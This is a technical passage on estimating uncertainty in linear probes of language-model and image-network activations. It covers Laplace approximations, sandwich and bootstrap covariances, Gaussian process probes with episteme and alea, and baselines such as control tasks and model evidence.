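A researcher can obtain a cone by drawing weight vectors from this Gaussian, measuring their angles to $\hat w$ and taking the angle that 95% of them fall within. Daxberger and colleagues mostly recommend applying the method only to a network's last layer, because the Hessian for all the weights would be enormous. A linear probe has one layer, so its full Hessian, 4,096 by 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, fits easily in memory.

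The Gaussian also changes the probe's predictions. For a new activation $h_*$, the score $w^\top h_*$ has mean $m = \hat w^\top h_*$ and variance $v = h_*^\top H^{-1} h_*$. A plain probe returns $\sigma(m)$. Averaging $\sigma$ over all the plausible scores gives approximately

$$P(y_*=1 \mid h_*) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The constant comes from replacing $\sigma(z)$ with the cumulative Gaussian $\Phi(z\sqrt{\pi/8})$, which has almost the same shape, the same slope at zero, and an exact formula for its average over a Gaussian. The correction divides the logit by a square root that is never below 1, so it moves probabilities towards one half but never past it, and the probe's accuracy stays the same.

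### A probe with two weights

Suppose a probe has two features and 20 training inputs. Feature one is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label (true for 1, false for −1) in 16 of the inputs. Feature two is 0 in every input. The prior precision $1/\tau^2$ is 1.

By symmetry, all 16 agreeing inputs have residual $1-\sigma(w_1)$ and the other four have $-\sigma(w_1)$, so the peak satisfies

$$w_1 = 16\,[1-\sigma(w_1)] - 4\,\sigma(w_1) = 16 - 20\,\sigma(w_1).$$

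The solution is $w_1 = 1.08$, where $\sigma(w_1) = 0.746$. The curvature is $20 \times 0.746 \times 0.254 + 1 = 4.79$, and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4.79} = 0.46$. The data add no curvature for the second weight, so its peak is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, as in the prior. The estimated direction is therefore $(1, 0)$, and moving the second weight by one standard deviation turns that direction by 43 degrees.

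For the input $(1, 0)$, which resembles the training data, the plain probe gives 0.75 and the corrected formula gives 0.74. For $(1, 3)$, the plain probe still gives 0.75 because the fitted second weight is 0. But the training data don't show what the second feature does, so the variance of the score rises to $0.21 + 9 \times 1 = 9.21$ and the corrected probability falls to 0.62.

Changing the prior changes these numbers a great deal:

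| Prior precision | First weight | Second weight | Turn from one standard deviation in the second weight | Plain probability for (1, 3) | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 ± 0.54 | 0 ± 3.16 | 67° | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.08 ± 0.46 | 0 ± 1.00 | 43° | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0 ± 0.32 | 38° | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The second weight has its prior standard deviation in every row, and more data with feature two at 0 would not change it.

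### 4,096 dimensions and 200 examples

A real probe has thousands of directions like feature two. With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the data can add curvature in at most 200 directions. The posterior variance in the other 3,896 or more is exactly $\tau^2$.

A weight vector of zero gives every statement a probability of one half, so its loss $L$ is $n\ln 2$. The loss at the peak $\hat w$ can't be higher, so the penalty $\lVert\hat w\rVert^2/2\tau^2$ is at most $n\ln 2$. For 200 statements, that limits the length of $\hat w$ to $16.7\tau$. A typical draw from the posterior has a component of length $\sqrt{3896}\,\tau = 62.4\tau$ in the directions without data, which are at right angles to $\hat w$. The angle between the draw and $\hat w$ is therefore at least about 75 degrees. The prior width $\tau$ cancels, so no choice of penalty can make the cone narrower than this. Even with 1,980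 statements, the size of the largest curated datasets of Marks and Tegmark, the minimum angle is 41 degrees.

Such a cone can also be far wider than the actual error. In the equal-variance example of the previous section, with 100 statements per class, a heavily penalised probe finds nearly the same direction as the difference in means, which is 49 degrees from the true direction. The Laplace cone for that probe is more than 80 degrees wide on each side for every value of $\tau$. The cone is so wide because a logistic probe models only the labels given the activations. Unlike the difference in means, it does not use the fact that the activations form two groups whose centres are separated along the concept direction.

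The error bar on the direction therefore mostly reflects the prior in this example. Predictions can still be confident, because $v$ depends only on the directions in which the new activation extends. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the activation for a statement similar to the training statements will often resemble the input $(1, 0)$. An activation from a very different kind of text is more likely to resemble $(1, 3)$.

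Researchers also set the prior implicitly when they preprocess the data. Gao and colleagues rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, then convert the weights back. If the prior variance is equal across the rescaled weights, it is larger for the original weights on coordinates that vary little. Keeping only the 50 directions of greatest variance is equivalent to setting the prior variance to zero in the other 4,046.

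The usual way to choose $\tau$ is to test several penalties on held-out data. Gao and colleagues compared this with a fixed penalty of $1/n$, which corresponds to $\tau = 1$ for the rescaled weights. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers, models and datasets. They also refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random fifth of the data each time, and measured the cosine between the resulting directions. The median cosine over 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. The 0.81 is poor, because the data shared between refits would give even averages of pure noise a cosine of about 0.80. The difference in means was again more stable than the tuned probe, on average across layers.

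Held-out accuracy can show which penalty gives the most accurate probe, but it provides almost no information about weights in directions where neither the training nor the test activations vary. Choosing $\tau$ by maximising the model evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior, has the same limitation. Both methods fit the prior width using directions where the activations vary, then apply it to directions where they don't.

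### How many examples a Gaussian needs

The Laplace approximation is exact in directions without data, because the posterior there is the Gaussian prior. Elsewhere, its accuracy depends on how close the true posterior is to Gaussian. It works well in the two-weight example, where numerical integration gives the first weight a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.47, and the approximation gives 1.08 and 0.46.

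The Laplace approximation does worse when the classes are separable, as they nearly are for many probes. Suppose all 20 labels agreed with the sign of feature one, and the prior standard deviation were 10. The approximation gives $5.8 \pm 3.8$ for the first weight, but the exact posterior has a mean of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 5.5. Every positive weight classifies all 20 inputs correctly, but a small weight such as 1 gives each label a probability of only 0.73, and all 20 together about 0.002. Large weights make the labels almost certain, and only the wide prior makes those weights less probable. The posterior therefore drops steeply below its peak and slowly above it, which a symmetric Gaussian cannot match.

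In *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, Katsevich (2023) worked out how the error grows with dimension. In a logistic regression example with $n$ examples and $d$ dimensions, the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation (the largest difference between their probabilities for any event) is at least a constant times $d/\sqrt n$, so $n$ must be much larger than $d^2$ for the whole distribution to be accurate. For 4,096 dimensions $d^2$ is about 17 million, and even for 50 it is 2,500. This bound applies when the data, not the prior, determine the posterior. Individual quantities can be more accurate than the whole distribution, and Katsevich gives a correction for the mean that uses third derivatives at the peak. In the two-weight example, it changes the estimated mean of the first weight from 1.08 to 1.12, the exact value.

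A good approximation to the posterior can still give a poor estimate of the sampling error. Sur and Candès (2018) demonstrated this for unpenalized logistic regression in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*. Having no penalty corresponds to a flat prior, which makes the Laplace covariance the textbook formula that statistical software uses for standard errors. Their simulation used 4,000 examples with 800 independent features, and the labels followed the logistic model exactly. Common rules of thumb treat this ratio, five examples per coefficient, as fairly safe.

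The fitted coefficients were nevertheless about 1.5 times too large on average. This made the probabilities too extreme, so the model could assign a probability near 0 or 1 to an outcome that was quite uncertain. For coefficients whose true value was zero, the standard deviation across repeated datasets was about 4.75, while the textbook formula evaluated at the true coefficients gives 2.66. A Laplace approximation comes closer to 4.75 because it uses the curvature at the fitted coefficients, but the software's standard errors for one coefficient, calculated in this way, stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 repetitions.

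Multiplying every coefficient by 1.5 lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction, so this bias affects only the probabilities, but the extra scatter also changes the direction. Based on Sur and Candès's numbers, the fitted vector is typically about 32 degrees from the true one, but a cone calculated with a standard error of 4.5, the upper limit, would be only 27 degrees.

Sur and Candès derived equations for the bias and variance that can be used to correct these errors. The equations depend only on the ratio of features to examples and the overall signal strength. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extended the results to correlated features. The correction divides each coefficient by the inflation factor and uses the larger standard deviation for its interval. But it requires an unpenalised estimate, so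 it doesn't cover a typical probe on a language model, which has more coefficients than statements.

With a penalty, the prior pulls the weights towards zero, which can offset or more than offset the inflation. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on probabilities in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, using a mathematical model of classification with Gaussian inputs and random features. When they chose the penalty for best accuracy, the plain classifier was overconfident, and the Laplace correction could help by lowering its confidence. Choosing the penalty for lowest loss already gave good calibration, which the correction made worse. Averaging over the full posterior also gave good calibration if they set the prior by maximising the evidence, which suggests that the problem was the Gaussian approximation, not Bayesian averaging.

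Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the calibration error to about 0.1 percentage points in the same model. Clarté and colleagues prefer it to the Laplace correction. But it applies the same constant to the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and it gives no error bar for the direction.

### When the logistic model is false

The formula $H^{-1}$ also assumes that the logistic model describes how the labels arise. This assumption fails if, for example, the true probability does not follow an S-shaped curve along a single direction, or if statements share wording and their labels are not independent. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the consequences. As data accumulate, the posterior still concentrates on the weight vector that best fits the population, but its spread no longer matches how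 much the estimate would vary between samples. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

The standard remedy is the sandwich covariance,

$$C = H^{-1} V H^{-1}, \qquad V = \sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2\, h_i h_i^\top,$$

which has the same form as the variance that Wenkmann and Garreau derived for concept activation vectors. The matrix $V$ measures how much the statements disagree about which way the weights should move. If the logistic model is correct, $(y_i-p_i)^2$ is equal to $p_i(1-p_i)$ on average, so $V$ matches the data's part of $H$. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the sandwich then reduces to $H^{-1}$. If the model is false, $V$ and $H$ differ and the sandwich gives the correct sampling variance in large samples. (With a penalty, the average gradient has to come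 out of $V$ first.)

In the two-weight example, suppose that the 20 inputs are five statements in four paraphrases each, and that all paraphrases of a statement have the same label and features. Four of the statements agree with feature one, and the fifth does not. The Laplace standard deviation for the first weight remains 0.46, because $H$ treats the 20 inputs as independent. If we account for the grouping by summing the gradients within each statement before squaring them, the standard deviation is 0.75. Five groups are too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the example shows how large the effect can be.

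*Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) tested such a correction on data with one level of grouping, using a model that assumed the wrong noise distribution, and obtained intervals with the correct coverage. Uncertainty estimates for high-dimensional probes are harder to correct. When a probe separates its training data by a wide margin, every residual $y_i - p_i$ is close to zero, and so is $V$, so the sandwich estimate gives almost no uncertainty.

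### What the bootstrap holds fixed

The sandwich covariance also connects the Laplace approximation to the bootstrap. Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026) show in *Ribbon* that giving the examples random weights and refitting, a smooth version of the bootstrap, produces the sandwich covariance in large samples. If the model is correct, this equals the Laplace covariance with a flat prior. Their method approximates the refits using the gradients and Hessian of a single fit, and holds the penalty fixed across draws.

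The bootstrap and the Laplace approximation differ most on the second weight in the example. Feature two is 0 in all 20 inputs, and therefore in every resample, so the penalty always sets its weight to 0. The bootstrap standard deviation is 0, compared with 1 for the Laplace approximation. A researcher who used only the bootstrap would conclude that the direction $(1, 0)$ is perfectly stable, although the Laplace approximation gives it an error bar of 43 degrees. For the first weight, with independent inputs, the standard deviation is 0.37 from the sandwich and 0.46 from the Laplace approximation.

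Both methods are valid, but the bootstrap measures how far the penalised estimate would move if the data changed, while the Laplace approximation describes which weights remain plausible given the observed data and the prior. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every resampled weight vector is a linear combination of the same 200 activations, so the bootstrap cannot represent errors outside their span. The Laplace cone includes those directions, but its width there comes only from the prior.

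Calculating both the Laplace and bootstrap cones is therefore more useful than choosing one. If the Laplace cone is much wider, most of its width probably comes from the prior, and a researcher should report the prior variance with it. A clearer report would split the posterior's total variance between directions where the data appreciably reduced the variance and directions where they did not.

### Uses on language models

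Most of the evidence for the Laplace approximation concerns predictions. Daxberger and colleagues applied it to the last layer of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and tested them on other kinds of images. Average confidence on these unfamiliar images fell from 76% to 69% with the default settings, and to 56% with a variant designed for such shifts in the data. Confidence distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images about equally well in all three cases, with scores of 92.1, 92.2 and 92.4 on a scale where 50 is chance. On text and image tasks with realistic changes between training and test data, the method's probabilities were much better calibrated than those of the plain networks and about as well calibrated as those from temperature scaling.

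Researchers have since used the Laplace approximation on language models. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which puts the Gaussian over the small set of weights trained in LoRA fine-tuning. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses a last-layer version to study models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Results differ on how best to turn the posterior into a probability. Daxberger and colleagues found that the formula with $\pi/8$ worked best for the last layer, while *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which sampling from the full Gaussian did better. The choice hardly matters for a two-class probe, because the average is a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate almost exactly. For the input $(1, 3)$, both the formula and numerical integration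 give 0.62.

All of these applications estimate how uncertain a model's answers are, and none estimates the uncertainty of a concept direction. Dakhmouche and colleagues come closer to probing, but they use the exact posterior of a linear model instead of the Laplace approximation. They trained one set of Bayesian linear models on questions that the language model had answered correctly and another on questions it had answered incorrectly. Each set predicted every layer's activations from those of the previous layer. A regression then used the probabilities from these models to predict whether a new answer was correct.

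On multiple-choice questions, this method scored 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.650 for the model's own confidence in its answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a regression on the raw activations, with no posterior, also scored 0.829. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.812 and the regression scored 0.811. Nearly all the improvement for Qwen3-8B therefore came from using the activations, and the Bayesian part added almost nothing to the ranking of answers.

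## Telling a fuzzy concept from too little data

When a probe returns 0.5 for a statement, the statement may be a borderline case, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The Laplace correction doesn't distinguish the two, because it also returns a single probability. People's doubt about whether an olive is a fruit is of the first kind. In a 1978 survey by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, 60% of participants called an olive a fruit, and 72% said the same of an avocado, 53% of a pumpkin and 40% of an acorn. Doubt about what counts as a "blicket" after seeing only one is of the second kind. A researcher who can't tell the two kinds of doubt apart doesn't know whether more labels are worth collecting.

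### A distribution over classifiers

The Gaussian process probes (GPP) of Wang and colleagues replace the single trained probe with a probability distribution over probes. Each probe is a function $g$ that turns an activation $a$ into the probability of a positive label. For an activation near many examples with mixed labels, most of these functions give values close to 0.5. For an activation far from every example, the functions give different values, which can average 0.5 even if few of them are close to 0.5.

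Before any data, $g(a)$ has a Beta$(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ distribution at every activation. This distribution is flat when $\epsilon = 1$, peaks at 0.5 when $\epsilon$ is larger, and concentrates near 0 and 1 when $\epsilon$ is smaller. Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their experiments on synthetic images, so their prior favored a clear-cut concept.

A separate Beta distribution at each activation would not let one example inform another, so GPP links them with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $k(a,a')$ is the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much an example at one tells us about the other. A Beta variable equals $t_\alpha/(t_\alpha+t_\beta)$, where $t_\alpha$ and $t_\beta$ are independent gamma variables that act as evidence for and against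 a positive label. GPP treats their logarithms, $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$, as Gaussian processes:

$$g(a) = \sigma\big(f(a)\big), \qquad f = f_\alpha - f_\beta, \qquad f_\alpha, f_\beta \sim \mathcal{GP}\!\left(\log\epsilon - \tfrac{v}{2},\; k\right), \qquad k(a,a) = v = \log\!\left(1+\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

A positive label should change the distribution at its activation from Beta$(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ to Beta$(\epsilon+s,\epsilon)$, where $s$ is the weight of one example. GPP does this by translating the label into two artificial measurements. The first gives $f_\alpha$ the value $\log(\epsilon+s) - v'/2$, with Gaussian noise of variance $v' = \log(1+\frac{1}{\epsilon+s})$. The second gives $f_\beta$ its prior mean, with noise variance $v$. For a negative label, $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$ swap roles. Translating labels into measurements is an approximation, but because the measurements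 have Gaussian noise, the posterior given them has an exact formula and needs no iterative training.

The last ingredient is the kernel:

$$k(a,a') = v\,\frac{a^\top a' + 1}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2+1}\,\sqrt{\lVert a'\rVert^2+1}}.$$

The published formula leaves out the squares, but without them $k(a,a)$ would not equal $v$. With the squares, $k$ is $v$ times the cosine between the two activations after appending a 1 to each. This makes $f$ linear in the extended, rescaled activation, so GPP is a Bayesian linear probe with a Gaussian posterior over its weights, much like the Laplace approximation.

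The kernel generalises widely from a single positive example. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 5$, the settings Wang and colleagues used, the example gives a probability of 0.98 at the same activation and 0.81 at an extended activation 60 degrees away. The probability returns to 0.5 only at a right angle.

### Judged probability, episteme and alea

GPP summarises the distribution of $g(a)$ with three numbers. The judged probability is its mean, $\mathbb{E}[g(a)]$. Episteme is its negative entropy, $-H[g(a)]$, which is meant to measure how much the probe knows about the label probability. Alea is the average entropy of the label when $g(a)$ is known,

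$$\mathbb{E}\big[-g\log g-(1-g)\log(1-g)\big],$$

and measures fuzziness. Its maximum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, for a label that is a coin toss.

The formulas give the following values for a new input whose activation matches the labelled ones exactly. The last column is alea subtracted from the entropy of the judged probability. This difference is the mutual information between the label and $g$, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies this measure to language models' outputs.

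| Labels seen | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 20 positive, 20 negative | 0.50 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| 1 positive | 0.98 | 3.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first three rows have the same judged probability, and episteme separates them as intended. But a single positive example has a higher episteme than forty mixed ones. When $g$ is probably close to 1, its plausible values fit into a narrow range, so its entropy is low and its episteme is high. Matching the episteme of that one example would take about 190 positive and 190 negative labels. Episteme is therefore only comparable between inputs with similar judged probabilities. The variance of $f$ tracks the amount of data better. It is 4.80 with no labels, 1.37 with one, 0.31 with two and 0.02 with forty.

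This problem affects the olive example too. Wang and colleagues report a judged probability of 57% that an olive is a fruit, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For the blicket they report 91%, 0.49 and 0.22. They treat fruit as a fuzzy concept about which the probe has plenty of evidence, and blicket as a new concept about which it has little. But the reported episteme values don't follow from their definition. Because $f$ is Gaussian, the judged probability and alea determine its mean and variance, and these give an episteme of about 0.45 for fruit and 1.6 for blicket, which reverses the order. A judged probability of 91% is also hard to reconcile with their rule that a probe with low episteme should give a probability near 0.5.

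Suppose a probe has narrowed $g$ down to either 0 or 1 but can't tell which. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use this case in *Position* to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The uncertainty is maximal if measured by mutual information, because the two candidates disagree completely, but almost minimal under definitions that count the remaining candidates. Episteme follows the second kind of definition, so an exact Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, would have an episteme of 6.3 before any data. GPP gives 0.05 only because its Gaussian approximation puts much less probability near 0 and 1.

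### Tests on coloured shapes and random noise

Wang and colleagues tested GPP on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images that vary in floor, wall and object colour, size, shape and orientation. They trained three image networks: one on colours, sizes and shapes, one on sizes and shapes, and one on colours. They probed each network for warm or cool colours and for size and shape. GPP ranked new images about as well as an ordinary linear probe, and both needed as few as 10 examples for colour. The network trained only on size and shape also represented colour well, presumably because colour is the only cue that separates an object from its background.

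The GPP paper created fuzzy concepts by randomly changing positive colour labels to negative, so that each positive image kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It compared GPP with 100 logistic probes, each trained on a bootstrap resample. When the true probability was 0.5 and there were eight or more examples, the bootstrap probes gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and the other half a probability below 0.2. The average was about right, but the predictions for individual images were badly wrong. GPP's predictions centred on 0.5 once episteme was high, and its alea rose towards the correct value of 0.69.

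The bootstrap probes probably failed because a probe with many coefficients can fit random labels perfectly. A stronger penalty might have helped, so the result doesn't show that every bootstrap would fail. Wang and colleagues scored the two methods by the correlation between estimated and true probabilities, and GPP did better at every sample size. But GPP's estimates are consistently too close to 0.5, which hardly affects the correlation. If a quarter of the labels at one activation are positive, GPP's estimate approaches 0.31 instead of 0.25 as the number of labels grows.

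The last experiments tested whether GPP can recognise inputs unlike its examples. They used the variance of $f$ instead of episteme, partly because the variance was less sensitive to the prior. On 3D Shapes, the probe had to separate 1,024 ordinary images from 1,024 images of random noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the experiments probed two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and CoCa, on ten tasks such as dogs against snakes, each with 128 photographs and 128 noise images. GPP did about as well as the best of four rival methods on each task. Random noise is easy to tell apart from ordinary images, so these tests don't show whether the variance would also flag an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

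### Later work

There has been little direct follow-up. *GPax* is a copy of the GPP code modified for a project named "assurance-uq". *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) also fits Gaussian processes to a frozen network, but it models the ambiguity of images and captions instead of a labelled concept. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* approaches the problem without Gaussian processes, using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model's predictions are confident where the smaller one's are uncertain, the uncertainty is probably due to missing knowledge. Linear probes on the smaller model's activations could predict these cases.

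*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, by Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), doesn't build on GPP, although its title suggests that it does. It uses model evidence to compare the shapes, such as a line, a circle or a helix, that the activations for a number might form while a language model does arithmetic. It has no counterpart to episteme or alea. Each value of a concept has its own noise variance, which includes all the scatter the shape doesn't explain, whether or not it comes from fuzziness. The method can leave the shape undecided when the evidence is too weak, but that result doesn't show whether more data would help.

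### When the layer lacks the information

In the 3D Shapes experiments the network represented colour clearly, so any fuzziness came from the labels. Labels can also look fuzzy because the probed layer isn't suited to the question. For example, an early layer of a language model might register whether a city and a country belong together and whether the sentence contains "not", without yet combining the two. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true, so truth depends on the combination. We can code each feature as 1 or −1 and give GPP ten statements for each of the four combinations, with the same settings as before.

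GPP then returns a judged probability of 0.50 for every statement, with an alea of 0.68 and an episteme of 1.0. More statements would raise the episteme and bring alea even closer to 0.69, so the results would point more strongly to truth being fuzzy. Yet the location of Paris is a definite fact, and the apparent fuzziness comes from the probe, because a linear function can't represent this combination. A kernel that treated the four combinations as unrelated would give the true statements a judged probability of 0.99 and an alea of 0.04 from the same forty activations.

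In other cases the fuzziness comes from the network. Arithmetic may be an example, since the probes of Poulis and colleagues detected correctness only at later layers. If an early layer has not yet computed the sum, no kernel can separate correct from incorrect equations there, and alea will be high. At a later layer, the same labels could give an alea near zero. The fuzziness comes from the concept only when people disagree about the labels, as with olives.

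Wang and colleagues describe alea as fuzziness "to the model", which covers all of these cases. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) instead count information missing from the layer as epistemic and limit the other category to ambiguous inputs, such as images where the concept is hard to see. To estimate both, they measure how well any direction in the layer can reproduce the concept scores of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. Across 215 concepts in an image network, this measure had a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the error rates of linear classifiers trained on human labels. The spread of 100 repeated estimates of each concept direction had a cosine similarity of −0.13 with the same error rates. Repeated estimates can agree closely even when the layer barely contains the concept, so their spread is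 a poor test of whether information is missing.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe the same dispute more generally. Some researchers call any error that remains with unlimited data aleatoric, even if the cause is that the model is too simple. Others count only what no model could predict from the inputs. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to estimate separately. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the two terms and deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand.

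Researchers often have to decide what to change next in a probe, and a high alea can't guide that decision without further checks. If 95% of annotators agree on each label, their disagreement accounts for an alea of only about 0.20, and anything well above that probably comes from the layer or the kernel. (This check is harder for deception, where the labels may be wrong.) A researcher can then try a more flexible kernel or another layer. Combining several layers gives the probe more features. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average but can raise epistemic uncertainty.

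Epistemic uncertainty doesn't always shrink with more data either. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example in which the answer depends on a hidden bit. No amount of training data reveals the bit, but one observation from another source does. A truth probe trained only on statements without "not" has a similar problem. Those statements are true exactly when the city and country belong together, so more of them can't show whether the probe has learned to detect truth or only that match.

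In the two-feature example, GPP trained on unlimited statements of this kind gives "The city of Paris is not in France" a 0.98 probability of being true. Poulis and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in real probes. The problem doesn't show in the judged probability, but it does show in the variance of $f$, which stays at two thirds of its prior value for every statement with "not". A few labelled statements containing "not" would expose the error.

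## Whether the concept is there at all

Whether a probe's accuracy is evidence that a network represents a concept depends on the baseline it is compared with. If a probe classifies 75% of 10,000 test statements correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.2% to 75.8%, which rules out guessing. But if a probe on an untrained copy of the network also scores 75%, training has added nothing that the probe can detect.

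*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe trained on layer 11 of a language model to recognise which of ten emotions a text described. The probe was right for 63.6% of new texts, compared with 10.0% for guessing and 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A classifier that used only the words in the text, without the language model, scored 54.6%. A probe on the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them, scored 54.5%. The layer-11 probe therefore scored 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the classifier that used only words.

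The margin of error on this 9-point difference is smaller if the researcher tests both classifiers on the same examples. Suppose two probes score 75% and 73% on the same 1,000 statements, and on 100 of these one probe is right and the other is wrong. The 2-point difference then has a margin of error of about 2 points. It would be about 4 points if each probe were tested on a separate set of 1,000 statements.

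### Candidate baselines

| Baseline | How to obtain it | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Guess, or always give the most common label | Guessing |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and retrain the probe | A lucky fit by a flexible probe |
| Random vectors | Replace every activation with random numbers | Success that needs no information about the input |
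| Text only | Train a classifier on the wording | Success from the wording features it uses |
| Random weights | Run the same inputs through the same network with random weights | Success that needs no training of the network |

Shuffling labels is a stricter test if it preserves some of the structure in the data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word a random label and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Probes on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, predicted parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

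But selectivity is hard to interpret. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal classifier for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially on a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe and how easily each word can be identified from the activations.

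Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to chains of reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain an activation is. They shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

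### Model evidence

Testing on new examples stops a flexible probe from getting credit for fitting noise. Model evidence does the same job without setting any data aside. It is the probability that a probe gives to the observed labels $y$, averaged over all the weight vectors in its prior:

$$p(y \mid X) = \int p(y \mid X, w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the evidence for two models. If the models were equally plausible before the data, it equals the odds between them afterwards.

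In the earlier probe with 20 inputs, the sign of feature one matches the label in 16. If the feature is unrelated to the concept, each label is a coin toss, and the probability of the 20 observed labels is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. The best single weight, 1.39, makes the labels 47 times more probable than that. This factor overstates the evidence for the feature, because we chose the weight after seeing the labels, and the best weight can never fit worse than a weight of 0. Averaging over a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 reduces the factor to 10, because the prior also includes weights that fit badly.

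The Laplace approximation shows where the reduction comes from. With the penalised loss $L$, prior variance $\tau^2$ and Hessian $H$ defined earlier,

$$\log p(y \mid X) \approx -L(\hat w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\tau^2 H).$$

The determinant grows with every direction in which the data narrow the posterior, so each weight fitted to the data lowers the evidence. A direction that the data leave unconstrained has curvature $1/\tau^2$ and does not lower the evidence.

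Now suppose each of the 20 statements has its own random vector in thousands of dimensions. These vectors are almost at right angles, so a probe can fit any set of labels perfectly. But under the prior, the scores of different statements are nearly independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The evidence is therefore about $0.5^{20}$, no better than coin tosses, however wide the prior is.

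In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used model evidence to compare representations on 28 language tasks. Most tasks concerned grammar, such as tense, case and parts of speech, in six languages. Four concerned whole passages, for example whether one sentence follows from another. The trained representations came from language models, including BERT and T5, and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. For each representation, Immer and colleagues chose the penalty and the type of probe (linear, or with one or two hidden layers) that gave the highest evidence.

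Random vectors did not beat the trained representations on any of the 28 tasks. Earlier studies based on accuracy had sometimes found that random vectors did better, which Immer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Some results were less expected, such as fastText beating BERT on tense.

The method partly guarantees the result for random vectors. As the penalty grows, any probe's predictions depend less on the activations, until they reflect only how common each label is. Immer and colleagues chose the best penalty for each representation, so a trained representation could hardly do worse than random vectors.

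The random baselines were also weak. One consisted of fresh random numbers for every example, which contain no information. For the grammar tasks, Immer and colleagues also used a fixed random vector for each word, which encodes only the word's identity. A language model with random weights is a stronger baseline, because its activations also depend on the surrounding words and their order.

On two of the passage tasks, the trained representations had only slightly higher evidence than random vectors. But the evidence is averaged per example, which can make a difference look smaller than it is. Over 2,500 independent examples, a difference of 0.01 in the average log evidence gives a Bayes factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

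### Networks with random weights

A probe can be accurate on an untrained network because the network's activations still depend on the input. With enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed this in a simulation with two underlying variables. Linear probes recovered both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network once it was about 100 units wide.

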